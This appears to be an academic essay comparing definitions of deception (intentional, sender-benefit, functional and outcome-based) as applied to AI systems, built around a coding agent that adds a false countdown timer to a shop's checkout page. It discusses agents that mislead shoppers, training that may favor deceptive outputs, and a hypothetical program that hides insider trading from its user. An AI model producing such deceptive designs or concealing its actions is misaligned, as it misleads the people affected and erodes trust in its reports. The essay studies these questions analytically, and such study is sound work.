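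The last of the three conditions depends on what the signaler believes, which is odd in a definition meant to avoid claims about an AI system's mind. It compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's belief rather than with the facts, so it can be met when the receiver's belief is true. It also cannot apply to a coding agent that has no belief about whether the shop's offer is ending. The definition would fit its purpose better if it required the receiver's belief to be false, as the survey's summary does.

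The survey is more useful for distinguishing deception from error in practice. A model that invents a reference because it lacks the real one has made an error. If the reference happens to impress a user, the error is beneficial but still an error. It becomes deception when the model consistently exploits such falsehoods. The survey lists three observable signs of this: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaler, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do.

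All three marks can be tested in a coding agent. Researchers could ask the agent for the same checkout page many times, sometimes requesting more sales and sometimes clear prices, and count the false timers. They could then show shoppers the page with and without the timer. In the ChatGPT experiment by Krauß and colleagues, requests for more sales led to deceptive designs. That is some evidence of the first mark, but the experiment was small and did not look specifically at false timers.

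In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) replaces benefit with a looser relation to the system's goals. On this account, an entity has the minimal capacity for deception if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs or prevent true ones, and if this behavior occurs because the false beliefs are "conducive to the entity's goals". As Thormann explains, a goal here is only something useful to ascribe to explain or predict behavior, and need not be an internal state that controls what the system does.

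Dung then profiles a system that meets this minimum on five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Skillfulness, for example, is how likely the system is to succeed when it deceives. One system can therefore be much more skilled at deception, or more inclined to it, than another that is also capable of it. This suits AI models, which vary widely, and Dung hopes eventually to extend the account to animals. However, the profile describes a system and does not settle whether a particular page was an act of deception.

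Thormann uses two cases to argue that referring to a sender's goals is not enough to exclude errors from deception. In the first, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks that Monday is Tuesday. When John mocks her for it, she shows him the phone and convinces him. She caused his false belief because his believing it would stop the mockery, but she only made a mistake. In the second, a language model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, which is false. When a user asks for a source, the model links to a forum post, which convinces the user. If the model has the goal of pleasing users, the false belief serves that goal, even though the model's answer agrees with everything it has learned.

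Mary's case is easier for a defender of the sender-benefit view, because she makes her mistake once and the view requires a systematic benefit. The emoji answer is systematic, since the model may give it to everyone who asks. The survey's first mark helps here, because the model would presumably give the same answer whether or not it pleased anyone, so the benefit does not explain the answer. Thormann's objection is still good against any version that adds up benefits without checking whether they make the behavior more likely. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more to deception than whether the behavior serves a goal.

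### Does the sender have to benefit?

People sometimes deceive others in ways that harm themselves. Artiga and Paternotte take a classification of lies from an experiment by the economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy. White lies help the person deceived and black lies harm that person, but either kind can harm the liar. Someone who spreads a damaging rumor, for example, risks being known as a gossip. Erat and Gneezy found that a fair number of participants would tell a lie that left them slightly worse off and helped someone else a lot. If these are cases of deception, its definition cannot require that the sender benefit.

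A biologist could answer that this view is not about human lies. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that harms itself by deceiving, so they imagined some. In one example, a few members of a species can detect an elusive predator, and they warn the others with the call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that is not ideal but is better than staying, while the caller attracts the predator's attention. Birch agrees with them that the sender need not benefit, but gives less weight to intuitions about ordinary lies. He argues that a definition should help research, and that biologists who define deception as benefiting the sender and harming the receiver will not look for other kinds.

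He also gives a real case in which deception helps the receiver. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, give a "purr call" when they feed their young. The nestlings learn to associate the call with food, and they respond to it more when they are hungry. After the young have left the nest, adults also purr in the minutes after an alarm call, when they have no food. The young birds come to them and so move away from the predator. This use of the call meets Birch's conditions, and the young benefit. It is not known whether the adults are worse off for calling, so the case shows that deception can be cooperative but not that it can be altruistic.

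The sender-benefit view can account for some of these cases by widening what counts as a benefit. Biologists sometimes use inclusive fitness, which also counts the offspring that an animal helps its relatives to have, and by this standard an adult babbler that saves a young relative does benefit. Similarly, one could say that people who lie to their own disadvantage still get what they want. But then "benefit" means achieving the liar's aims, so the definition again depends on the mental states it was supposed to avoid.

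This objection matters more for AI-built artifacts than the shortage of animal examples suggests. When a coding agent adds a false timer for a shop, the shop gets the money. The agent is like an employee who lies for an employer without getting a commission. If the sender itself has to benefit, the agent deceives only if it gains something.

### What would benefit a coding agent?

Reward is the most measurable candidate for the benefit, but developers give rewards in training, and an agent that builds a page for a paying customer normally receives none. Its parameters stay the same however many shoppers the timer misleads. Even if the developer later trained the agent on the shop's approval of the page, that reward would not meet Searcy and Nowicki's definition, which requires the *receiver's* response to benefit the sender. The receivers are the shoppers, and an owner who approves the page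 before it opens has not yet seen any of them buy. Only a reward tied to sales figures would make the agent gain from the shoppers' mistake. Rewards in earlier training may still explain why the agent adds timers, but what its behavior was selected for is a question for the functional view.

Success at the task is a better candidate for the sender's benefit. It is close to Dung's thin notion of a goal and to a second measure that Kenton and colleagues allow, the objective inferred from the system's behavior outside its training conditions. If the task is to raise sales, every hurried purchase contributes to success. A researcher can usually identify the task from the request, without knowing anything about the agent's internal states.

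The survey also mentions continued use and positive evaluations. A shop that earns more from its new page may hire the agent again, and more copies of the agent will run. This resembles biological success, but it is far too broad as a test of deception. Any flaw that pleases customers would benefit the agent, and because the survey also accepts potential and indirect gains, it is hard to think of a popular product whose faults would not qualify. The test is useful only with the survey's three marks, which would have to show that the agent adds more false timers when the timers are more likely to bring the shop back.

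### Verdicts on the five timers

If success at the task is the benefit, the agent deceives shoppers in version (b), where the shop asked for more sales, as long as the prospect of sales explains why the agent added the timer. The same is true of version (d). The line in the agent's notes is evidence about why the timer is there, but the view does not require the agent to have foreseen what shoppers would believe. This is the largest difference from the intentional view, which left (b) in doubt without such evidence.

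In version (a), the shop asked only for a checkout page. A shopper's hurried purchase does not help the agent complete that task, so on this view the agent has added a misleading element without deceiving anyone, unless tests showed that it pursues sales even when nobody has asked for them. In version (c), the task was to build a false timer. The agent has completed it once the timer runs, even if no shopper believes it, so strictly the agent does not deceive. Those who find this hard to accept have a reason to count the shop's gain instead of requiring that the sender benefit.

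The shop's case is simpler because it displays the page and profits from each shopper the clock misleads. It meets Skyrms's conditions for deceiving its customers in versions (a) to (d), even though the owner in (a) may not know that the clock restarts.

The same reasoning causes trouble in version (e). The agent does not count as a deceiver, since the restart defeats its task of building a real ten-minute offer. But the faulty clock repeatedly misinforms shoppers, and the shop gains each time, so Skyrms's conditions would make the shop a deceiver because of a programming bug. Artiga and Paternotte raise a similar objection, imagining a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They regard this as a collective error, because the misuse did not spread through its effects. Birch's fourth condition gives a better answer, that the shop is not deceiving anyone, since nobody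 has kept the restart for what it earns. If the shop discovers the bug and leaves it in place because sales have risen, it deceives its customers from then on.

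## The view that deceiving is having the function of misleading

On Birch's account, the faulty clock in version (e) does not deceive anyone, because nobody has kept the restart for what it earns. This explanation depends on the past, specifically on why the restart is there. The functional view bases its whole definition on such reasons. It holds that a behavior or trait deceives when it misleads and misleading is its function.

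### How things get their functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Artiga and Paternotte explain the difference through history. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, while the noise is a by-product that didn't help. The selected function of a trait or behavior is the past effect that explains why it spread or lasted, so the heart's selected function is pumping blood. A screwdriver has a design function, which is the effect its designer intended. Its function is to turn screws, even if nobody ever uses it.

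A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood, which is why the arrest counts as a failure of the heart. Similarly, the clock in version (e) has the design function of showing when the offer ends, but it fails to do so.

### A definition without benefit

Artiga and Paternotte define a deceptive state, which can be a trait, a piece of behavior or an utterance, by two conditions:

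- it has the function of causing a misinformative state in the target, or of keeping the target from acquiring some piece of information;
- it does lead to a misinformative state.

They leave open at this point what counts as a "misinformative state", and critics later challenged them on it. Like the traditional definition, the second condition requires deceiving to succeed, so a clock may have the function of misleading without deceiving a shopper who sees through it.

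The definition meets the error condition through function alone. When a capuchin monkey mistakes something for a predator and gives an alarm call, the call misinforms the other monkeys. But capuchins have alarm calls because the calls carried true information about predators often enough, so their function is not to misinform. An intention to mislead could have given this call a different function, but the mistaken monkey has no such intention. The call is therefore not deceptive, even if the monkey gets more food as a result.

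Capuchins give what look like deliberate false alarms near food, and these sound the same as real alarms. On this view, calling near food when no predator is around must therefore count as a separate behavior with its own history. The same applies to countdown timers. Programmers may have copied countdown code in general because it shows deadlines, but copied code that sets a new deadline at every visit because it hurries shoppers who have no deadline.

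This view also makes Thormann's seahorse emoji example easier to classify. If the model confirms the emoji's existence because training favored agreement with internet forums, the answer's function is not to mislead users, however much it pleases them.

Artiga and Paternotte accept that deceivers usually benefit and targets usually lose. On their account, targets lose because false information tends to lead to worse choices, and deceivers benefit because traits tend to acquire functions by helping the organisms that have them. Biologists can therefore still use benefit and harm as evidence of deception. But a lie that harms the liar and helps the listener is also deception, because the liar's intention gives it the function of causing a false belief. The view also makes it unnecessary to say what a coding agent gains from a false timer when the shop keeps the money, because whether the agent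 deceives depends on why it adds such timers.

Another reason they want one definition for people and animals is that it can be hard to tell whether a monkey intends to mislead. Under a theory that treats intentional and unintentional deception as separate subjects, no one can classify the monkey's behavior until they know whether it was intentional. The same problem arises with coding agents.

### Deceiving without sending a signal

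The sender-benefit view defines deceptive signals, but a stick insect does not seem to send any. Artiga and Paternotte use the definition of the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behavior of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. Predators have not evolved a response to stick insects. The insect survives because a bird treats it like a twig. Passion flowers bear structures that look like the eggs of *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plant, and the butterflies avoid them. A cichlid fish from Lake Malawi plays dead and attacks the small scavengers that approach.

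Calling all of these signals would erase a distinction biologists need between signals and cues. A cue carries information without having evolved to do so. Lengthening days, for example, are a cue of spring for some plants, which flower in response, but daylight would count as a signal if anything an organism can learn from were one.

*We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception* (Krstić 2023) also concludes that functional accounts, unlike signal-based ones, can explain deceivers that send no signals. Birch does not really dispute this, since he limits his definition to signals and allows that biologists might also want a notion of deception that covers fixed camouflage.

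The point matters for artifacts because many of them assert nothing. The checkout page contains the words "Offer ends in", but a bare clock running down beside a reduced price would probably mislead many shoppers too. A data set can contain invented rows in the same format as the measured ones, and a program can show a progress bar unconnected to any work. An investigator who takes the functional view asks why the rows or the bar are there and whether they mislead anyone. A signal-based definition would first require showing that they are signals and working out what they mean.

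### Deception as mimicry

*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) later made the definition more specific by treating deception as a kind of mimicry, in which a mimic resembles a model, as a stick insect resembles a twig. Many biologists instead treat mimicry as a kind of deception.

Their definition relies on representational states, which are states of the receiver that are about some aspect of the world and can be accurate or inaccurate. These states need not involve concepts or conscious thought. A trait mimics a model's trait if its function is to cause the same representational state in the receiver that the model would cause, by partially copying the model. The mimicry is deceptive if its function is to cause that state *with false content*. For example, a bird that looks at a stick insect ends up in the state that a twig would have caused, even though no twig is there.

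Some mimicry is not deceptive by this standard. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a predator that has tried one learns to avoid both. The resemblance keeps the predator from telling which species it has met, but its function is not to make the predator represent anything falsely.

The copy only has to be good enough to fool the observer. The spider-tailed viper's tail looks only roughly like a spider, but it still attracts birds. The thing copied does not have to exist. The caterpillar of the moth *Hemeroplanes triptolemus* resembles a snake, but no particular species of snake. This allows Artiga and Paternotte to include human lies in their account. A liar's sentence copies what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has ever said that sentence before, and the liar's intention gives it the function of causing a false belief.

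The restarting clock fits this pattern closely, with an honest timer as its model. The clock copies everything the shopper can see, including the label and the moving digits, but not the stored deadline. It makes the shopper believe, as an honest timer would, that the offer ends in ten minutes, but the belief is false. Whether the clock is *deceptively* mimicking an honest timer depends on whether producing this belief is its function.

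The mimicry account handles the case that Skyrms's measure of misinformation could not, in which false timers are so common that a timer carries no information. On this account, a false timer deceives the shoppers who trust it if it has the function of producing their false belief. This holds however few honest timers remain, and could hold even when none do, because the thing a mimic imitates need not exist.

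The later definition narrows the earlier one by dropping the clause about keeping the target from acquiring information. Artiga and Paternotte dropped it because they now think hiding the truth should not count as deceiving. On this version, a checkout page that leaves out a delivery fee is deceptive only if its function is to produce or maintain a false belief, for example by showing a subtotal in the place and style of a final total. Kenton and colleagues count withholding as possible deception, so their standard would be easier to meet.

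The account may also be too narrow. Artiga and Paternotte do not count markings that make an animal's shape hard to see by breaking up its outline as mimicry, because the markings copy nothing. A page whose confusing layout misleads shoppers about a price does not obviously copy anything either. Artiga and Paternotte leave open whether mimicry covers every case of deception. Their earlier definition does not require a copy, so it would cover the confusing page.

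### Aiming at the result without knowing the function

When people deceive, Artiga and Paternotte mostly take the function of misleading to come from intention. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, goes further and argues that a thing is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. On this view, people can deceive without intending to, but never by accident or by mistake.

His analysis separates the function of a behavior from its result. It has four conditions:

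- the behavior has some result, usually a beneficial one;
- it brings about this result by misleading;
- misleading is its function;
- it helps to mislead someone, in part because misleading is its function.

A behavior is deception because it has the function of misleading and performs that function. The conditions about the result explain why people and animals behave this way. The western hog-nosed snake misleads predators by playing dead, so they leave it alone. If the performance also fools a passing animal that would never have eaten the snake, Krstić still counts this as deception, although the snake gains nothing.

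Whether someone has been deceived does not depend on whether the deceiver gets the result he wants. Suppose a stranger writes that a distant uncle has left the reader a fortune, and asks for ten dollars to cover the transfer. A reader who recognizes the trick but sends the money out of pity has not been deceived, though the stranger gets the money. Another reader may believe the letter but not have ten dollars, and he has been deceived even though the stranger gets nothing. In the same way, a shopper who believes the restarting clock but decides not to buy has been deceived, while one who ignores the clock and buys has not.

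Given this separation, a person can know the result of a behavior but not its function. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the belladonna plant to widen their pupils, because people found this beautiful. According to more recent research, pupils widen when a person looks at someone sexually attractive, and this may be why men find large pupils appealing. If so, the extract worked by giving a false impression of arousal. The women knew that it made them more attractive, but not why. Krstić calls such behavior deceptive, and reserves "deceitful" for behavior by which someone intends to mislead.

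A coding agent could be in a similar position if it adds false timers because they are correlated with higher sales, without representing what shoppers believe. A defender of the intentional view may answer that the belladonna users misled people without deceiving them, and that only someone who already accepts the functional view would call it deception. Krstić replies that the users also count as deceivers under the sender-benefit view and Birch's account. But those definitions were designed for animals, so their agreement gives a defender of the intentional view little reason to abandon it.

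### Functions without genes

The use of belladonna did not evolve by natural selection, so Krstić needs a theory on which habits and practices can also acquire functions. He takes one from the philosopher Justin Garson's *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016). On this theory, a trait gets its function from whatever it did that led to differential reproduction or retention among the members of a population.

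Differential reproduction means that some members of a population leave more copies than others. Zebra stripes deter biting flies, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, and deterring flies became the stripes' function. Differential retention means that some things last longer than their rivals. Nerve cells do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. Garson also gives the example of an infant that learns by trial and error that a more piercing cry is better at attracting its father. The habit of crying that way then has the function of attracting him, although nothing has reproduced.

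He thinks some social institutions may acquire functions in this way. By the same reasoning, features of a web page could too. If a shop tries several checkout pages and keeps the one that sells most, the features responsible for the sales would acquire functions, even if nobody at the shop understands how they work.

Critics object that the theory attributes functions to too many things. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because of their hardness, but a rock that erodes has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that the rocks do not form a population, since one rock's erosion does not affect another's. His critics then described a rockslide, in which rocks collide and the hard ones survive by breaking the soft ones. Garson has accepted that this case requires him to revise the theory substantially. The difficulty is less serious when the theory is applied to pages that a shop compares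 and keeps or discards, because people readily attribute functions to artifacts and describe them as broken.

Another dispute, over which of a trait's effects is its function, affects deception more directly. A heart pumps, which circulates blood, which helps keep the animal alive. Fagerberg and Garson argue in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* that only the most immediate of these activities, pumping, is the heart's function. If keeping the animal alive were the heart's function, it would also be the function of the liver and the lungs. And if circulating blood were its function, a clot in an artery would make a healthy heart defective, since the heart could no longer circulate blood. Krstić relies on this idea when he calls misleading the function of a behavior and treats the gain as only a result.

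If applied strictly, however, the idea threatens his account. The false timer misleads shoppers by counting down, and it increases sales by misleading them. Its nearest activity is counting down, so misleading shoppers would be only a result, like the sales. Fagerberg and Garson concede that almost every theorist who has studied the question in depth allows more distant functions, and Artiga has since co-written a defense of them. The functional view of deception is safer if it allows them too, because the timer can then have several functions at once, and misleading shoppers need only be one of them.

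### What the target has to get wrong

Birch's main objection concerns the "misinformative state" in the original definition. If this means a false belief, the definition excludes the deception of insects and other animals that may have no beliefs. If it means, as it does for Skyrms, a state that raises the probability of something untrue, the definition includes far too much.

An animal with too few signals to give each situation its own may use one signal for two situations. If the signal's function is to produce the state it produces in receivers, the definition classifies it as deceptive, even though the sender is informing them as well as it can. The shop's honest "Last few days" banner would be deceptive for the same reason.

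In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte concede that neither reading works and replace "misinformative state" with "false representational state". An ambiguous signal hides part of the truth, but it does not normally have the function of making the receiver represent something false. The banner makes shoppers believe that a few days remain, which is true, so it is not deceptive.

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis raise the same objection as Birch. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they also describe a puzzle about mimicry. An animal that meets a mimic seems to learn something true, that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. If so, nothing has misled it. Fallis and Lewis solve the puzzle with a new account of what signals mean.

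Artiga and Paternotte also need an account of what the receiver's state means, because their reply works only if it means "twig" and not "twig or stick insect". They could define meaning through function as well. On a simple version, a state represents twigs if the mechanism that produces it has the function of producing it when there is a twig. When a stick insect triggers the state, the state still means "twig" and is therefore false. Functions would then determine both what the receiver's state represents and what the deceiver's trait is for.

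A drawback of this reply is that an organism that represents nothing cannot be deceived. Bacteria communicate, and some of them may appear to deceive others. Artiga and Paternotte answer that bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition, and that if they do not, these cases merely resemble deception. Birch would rather avoid the issue with a definition that biologists can apply without settling what a signal means. He thinks that animal signals have definite false content only in special circumstances.

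This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of deception in nature, but much less so for an account of deceptive web pages, because shoppers have beliefs and researchers can ask them what they think a timer means.

### The problem of unknown histories

On theories like Garson's, a trait's function depends entirely on its history, not on what it can do now. Two checkout pages could therefore have identical code while only one has the function of misleading. Someone who examines a page cannot determine its function from the code, and the relevant history may be lost.

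For animals, Artiga and Paternotte's earlier paper offers a partial answer. Deception usually benefits the deceiver and harms the target, so biologists can look for these effects and infer a probable function. The history also need not be long, because Artiga and Paternotte follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in counting the effects that explain why a trait has persisted *recently*. Feathers, for example, first regulated body temperature and only later acquired the function of flight.

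This also answers the worry that deception never lasts long enough to acquire a function, because targets keep getting better at detecting it. Some male scorpionflies imitate females to obtain the insects that other males offer as courtship gifts, and then give them to real females. The trick has never spread to all males, yet Artiga and Paternotte have no doubt that it is an adaptation. False timers could likewise have the function of misleading even if most timers were accurate and shoppers were gradually learning to ignore them.

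Artifacts often leave better records than animals do. A shop may still have its instructions to the agent, earlier versions of the page and the sales figures it used to choose between them. But the biological theory does not apply straightforwardly to artifacts. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that fitness has no cultural counterpart and that philosophers have misunderstood the role of selection even in biology. It recommends studying how people reproduce and use objects. For the timer, that would mean finding out who copied it from whom and why they kept it.

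When the maker is an AI system, each source of function raises a problem. A design function requires a designer's intention. If the shop ordered a false timer, the shop supplies that intention, but if the agent alone chose the timer, whether it has a design function depends on the disputed question of whether AI systems have intentions. A selected function requires no intention, but someone has to find out whether training favored false timers *because* they misled people. The developer can investigate that much more easily than a shopper or a regulator can.

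A trick that an agent has never used before is a harder case for the functional view, because the trick has no history of its own. The philosopher Ruth Millikan distinguishes direct functions, which come from a thing's own history of selection, from derived functions. Garson explains that a new thing has a derived function if something with a direct function produces it, in the right way, as a means of fulfilling that function. If training had given an agent the function of misleading shoppers, a new trick that it produced for that purpose would have this function from the start. Without such training or an intention to mislead, the trick's first use counts as an error on the functional view, however well it works.

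### The five timers on the functional view

The timer and the agent need to be judged separately, because a timer can have the function of misleading even if the agent's behavior does not. The table is based on the assumption that some shoppers believe the timer.

| Version | Is the timer deceptive? | Does the agent deceive? | Does the agent's verdict depend on training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The shop asked only for a page | Possibly, if it copies a design that shops kept because it misled | Only if training favored adding such timers because they mislead | Yes |
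| (b) The shop asked for more sales | Possibly, for the same reason | On the same condition, even if the agent aims only at sales | Yes |
| (c) The shop asked for a false timer | Yes, through the shop's intention | Disputed | Yes |
| (d) The agent's notes predict the false belief | Yes, if the agent intended that belief; otherwise as in (b) | Yes, if the agent intended that belief; otherwise as in (b) | Only if it had no such intention |
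| (e) The restart is a bug | No, it is an honest timer that fails | No | No |

Versions (a) and (b) differ less on this view than on the sender-benefit view, where the shop's request for sales made the difference. The request still matters if training favored false timers only in response to requests of that kind. The agent in (b) is then like the women who used belladonna, because it pursues a result by means whose function it may not represent.

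In (d), the line in the notes does not settle the matter, because foreseeing an effect does not make it a function. Doctors know that hearts thump, but that knowledge does not make thumping the purpose of a heart.

In (c), the shop deceives its customers however the agent was trained. Whether the agent deceives them is less clear. If training favored building whatever the agent is asked to build, the direct function of its behavior is to carry out instructions, and one could conclude that it deceives no one. One could also use Millikan's distinction to argue that carrying out this particular instruction has the derived function of misleading shoppers. The agent would then be a deceiver whenever it builds a false timer to order, knowingly or not. This is hard to accept for an agent that had no way of telling that the timer was false.

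The timer in (e) is an error, but its copies might not be. If other shops copied the page because it sold well, including the timer's restart, their timers would have spread because they mislead shoppers. They would then have the function of misleading, even though the code began as a programmer's bug and no shop had looked into why it worked.

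## The view that the effect on the target is enough

A shopper who trusts the restarting clock forms the same false belief whether the restart is a trick or a bug. On the outcome view, that false belief is enough to make the page deceptive, regardless of what the agent intended, what it gained or why it adds timers.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney developed the view for AI-generated text in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). He calls a statement, meaning a piece of text of any length, deceptive about a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". He defines manipulation similarly, by the effect on her choices instead of her beliefs.

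### Semi-ideal conditions

A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about the question. Information is available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that the person understands all of it or reasons well. The conditions are modest so that researchers can roughly recreate them and find out what people conclude.

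The standard is therefore what she would believe, which may differ from the truth. Tarsney chose it to avoid approving of paternalism. Suppose an AI system hides evidence about the side effects of vaccines, so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. This is deception on Tarsney's definition if those people would have been more hesitant after seeing all the evidence. It would not be deception if deceiving meant leading people away from what the evidence supports.

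This choice can make an accurate web page count as deceptive. Some people would still believe a conspiracy theory after reading all the evidence against it, and a page that persuades such a person to give up the theory moves her away from the belief she would endorse. The problem hardly affects the timer, because few people who had seen its code would still trust it.

### Why hold AI to a stricter standard?

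People tolerate mild deception from one another. A lawyer may claim confidence in a client's case that she doesn't have, and a car maker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks the harm stays manageable because people expect such behavior and are roughly equally persuasive. But AI systems can produce far more persuasive content and tailor it to individuals, and they may learn to mislead very effectively without stating anything false. People may also come to trust them as blindly as many drivers trust navigation apps.

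Under the stricter standard, the car advertisement is deceptive if buyers who knew about both awards would think less of the car's safety. Many ordinary product pages would also count as deceptive. A shop might complain that a human designer could publish the same page freely. Both pages would be equally deceptive under the definition, since they have the same effect, so the stricter standard only concerns how much deceptiveness to tolerate from AI. The case for it is strongest when an agent builds pages for thousands of shops, because its bad habits would reach far more shoppers than one designer's could.

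### From statements to artifacts

Tarsney's definition covers text, and a bare clock contains almost none. Extending it to artifacts requires several decisions.

An artifact is deceptive only with respect to some question. For the timer, the question is whether the discount will end when the clock reaches zero. The rest of the page may be accurate about prices and delivery, so the page as a whole can't simply be classed as deceptive or not. If any question counted, nearly every page would be deceptive about something. For example, a polished design may make the shop seem slightly larger than it is. A sensible limit is to consider only questions that affect what visitors decide to do on the page.

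A page also isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so whether it counts as deceptive can depend on who opens it. Some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia as therapy. The manufacturers designed the dolls as toys, but *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) reports that many of these people come to believe the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some will give up their bed for it. A child who plays with the same doll usually knows what it is. For a checkout page, the relevant people are the shoppers who visit it, not the programmers who could read its code.

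What an informed visitor would know also matters. Anyone can discover the restart by reloading the page, so that information is available. But if an agent fills a data set with invented measurements and no public record reveals it, a reader with all the available information would still trust the data. Taken literally, Tarsney's definition would not count that data set as deceptive. An extension to artifacts should therefore include information that only the maker or commissioner holds, such as logs and original measurements.

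Finally, "tends to" needs an interpretation for artifacts that mislead only some visitors. Suppose 100 shoppers see the discount. An informed shopper would know that it has no chance of ending when the clock reaches zero. Without a clock, each of the 100 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will end within ten minutes. With the clock, 30 of them trust it, while 70 recognize a familiar trick:

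| Shoppers | Belief without the clock | Belief with the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who trust it | 20% | 90% |
| 70 who do not | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 34% |

The average belief is now 14 points further from the informed one, which makes the clock deceptive. But if "tends to" means "does so for most people", the clock is not deceptive, because it has moved most of the shoppers closer to the informed belief. The average can also be misleading. If only 12 shoppers trusted the clock, the average would be 19.6 percent, slightly closer to the informed belief than without the clock, although the sceptics' improvement does nothing for those 12. It is better to judge the groups separately, conclude that the clock is deceptive for the shoppers who trust it, and then find out how many there are.

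Many shoppers may be sceptical of countdown timers. Researchers quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals* think that time limits often fail online because shoppers recognize the clocks as an attempt to pressure them. But a shopper can notice the pressure and still believe the deadline, so a test has to measure beliefs as well as purchases. It also has to separate the effect of the timer from that of any discount shown with it. Tiemessen's *The time is ticking* does this in an online experiment with 245 people, by comparing shoppers who saw only a discount with shoppers who saw a discount and a false timer. A third group saw no special offer.

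Because the outcome view considers what shoppers believe, a false timer can deceive them even when most timers are false, unlike on Skyrms's measure.

### The case for looking only at effects

The main argument for the view is that harm to the target does not depend on the maker's state of mind. Tarsney argues that if an AI system can persuade consumers to buy a harmful product, "it poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head". Sometimes nobody intends the false belief. A political campaign might have a language model write individual messages to voters without anyone on the staff knowing that some are false. The shop in version (a) may also not know that its timer is false.

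Effects are also easier to observe than intentions. Researchers can compare what people believe before they see an artifact, after they see it, and after they have studied the relevant information. This is practical for one checkout page but not for everything an AI model produces. Tarsney estimates that assessing one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and so proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading content and add context.

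Thormann agrees about the danger but thinks a system's internal states help to predict it. A system that keeps track of what its audience believes can adapt its behavior to those beliefs, while one that has only a habit of misleading probably cannot. Tarsney also allows that a system that intends to deceive might succeed in a wider range of circumstances. Internal states are therefore worth studying before giving an agent more work, but they matter less for a finished page, which misleads the same shoppers whichever kind of agent built it.

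### Banal deception

In *Deceitful Media*, the media scholar Simone Natale (2021) also describes deception that requires no intention to lie. Natale uses the term "banal deception" for misleading effects that are part of how a technology ordinarily works. Cinema relies on a weakness of human vision that makes a rapid series of still images look like movement. A voice assistant's humanlike voice encourages people to attribute a personality to the assistant, even when they know it is software.

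Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, adds that intention is especially hard to establish in digital media. Outsiders can rarely trace a feature to a particular designer's choice, and algorithms also contribute to the result. On this account, a language model that states something false may be working normally, because it produces plausible text whether or not it is true.

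The idea fits version (a) well, because countdown clocks are so common that an agent might add one as routinely as it adds a shopping cart. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply the idea to deceptive design, where research has focused on visible tricks. They argue that generative AI builds deception into default settings, automated suggestions and conversation, where users are less likely to notice it.

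Banal deception is still a different idea from Tarsney's. A cinemagoer sees movement without believing that anything on the screen is moving, so a film can involve banal deception without being deceptive by Tarsney's definition. Natale also prefers the word "deception" to "illusion" because designers work toward these effects. He answers the possible objection that this makes all perception a kind of deception by placing deception on a spectrum, with fraud and lies at one end, and judging whether a case is acceptable by its outcomes. Tarsney's comparison with an informed visitor at least provides a test for when a page becomes deceptive, which the spectrum does not.

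In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues count false, inaccurate or misleading answers from ChatGPT as deception, without assuming that the system has any goal or plan. In their survey of 220 people, the most common kinds were over-simplified answers, which 54 percent had encountered, and outdated ones, which 42 percent had encountered, although an outdated answer is usually just a mistake.

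### When honest errors count as deception

The main objection to the outcome view is that it counts mistakes as deception. Thormann raises it against Tarsney's definition, using the same two cases that were problems for definitions based on a sender's goals. Under Tarsney's definition, Mary's mistake about the date is deceptive, because John would have believed otherwise if he had seen the correct date. Yet if he accused her of deceiving him, she could fairly reply that she had believed the wrong date herself.

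The language model's answer about the seahorse emoji also counts as deceptive on this view, since the official list of emojis is public and an informed user would know the answer is false. So does any "hallucination" (a falsehood that a model makes up without aiming to mislead) that tends to convince people. Thormann does not expect a definition to classify every unusual case correctly, but thinks it should exclude most clear cases of error.

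The words "tends to" exclude some errors, but only the target's. If one shopper misreads an accurate timer, the timer is not deceptive, because it doesn't usually mislead people. But a mistake by the maker can mislead every visitor, and the definition would then count the result as deceptive.

### Judging the product without blaming the maker

A defender of the outcome view can reply that it classifies products and does not assign blame. Tarsney leaves open whether an AI system is blameworthy for deceiving people, and Thormann concedes that the definition is about deceptive statements, not deception itself. Sharkey and Sharkey also treat responsibility separately. They hold that a robot deceives people who come to believe it loves them, whether or not anyone intended this, and that its developers and sellers bear some responsibility if they should have foreseen a harmful deception.

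An example in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows why the product and its maker need to be judged separately. A program tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and does not admit it. That looks deceitful, but nothing in the program selected the result for its effect on the user. Shkolnikov accepts that a definition based on behavior can help classify risks, but considers it too coarse to explain why a system acted as it did.

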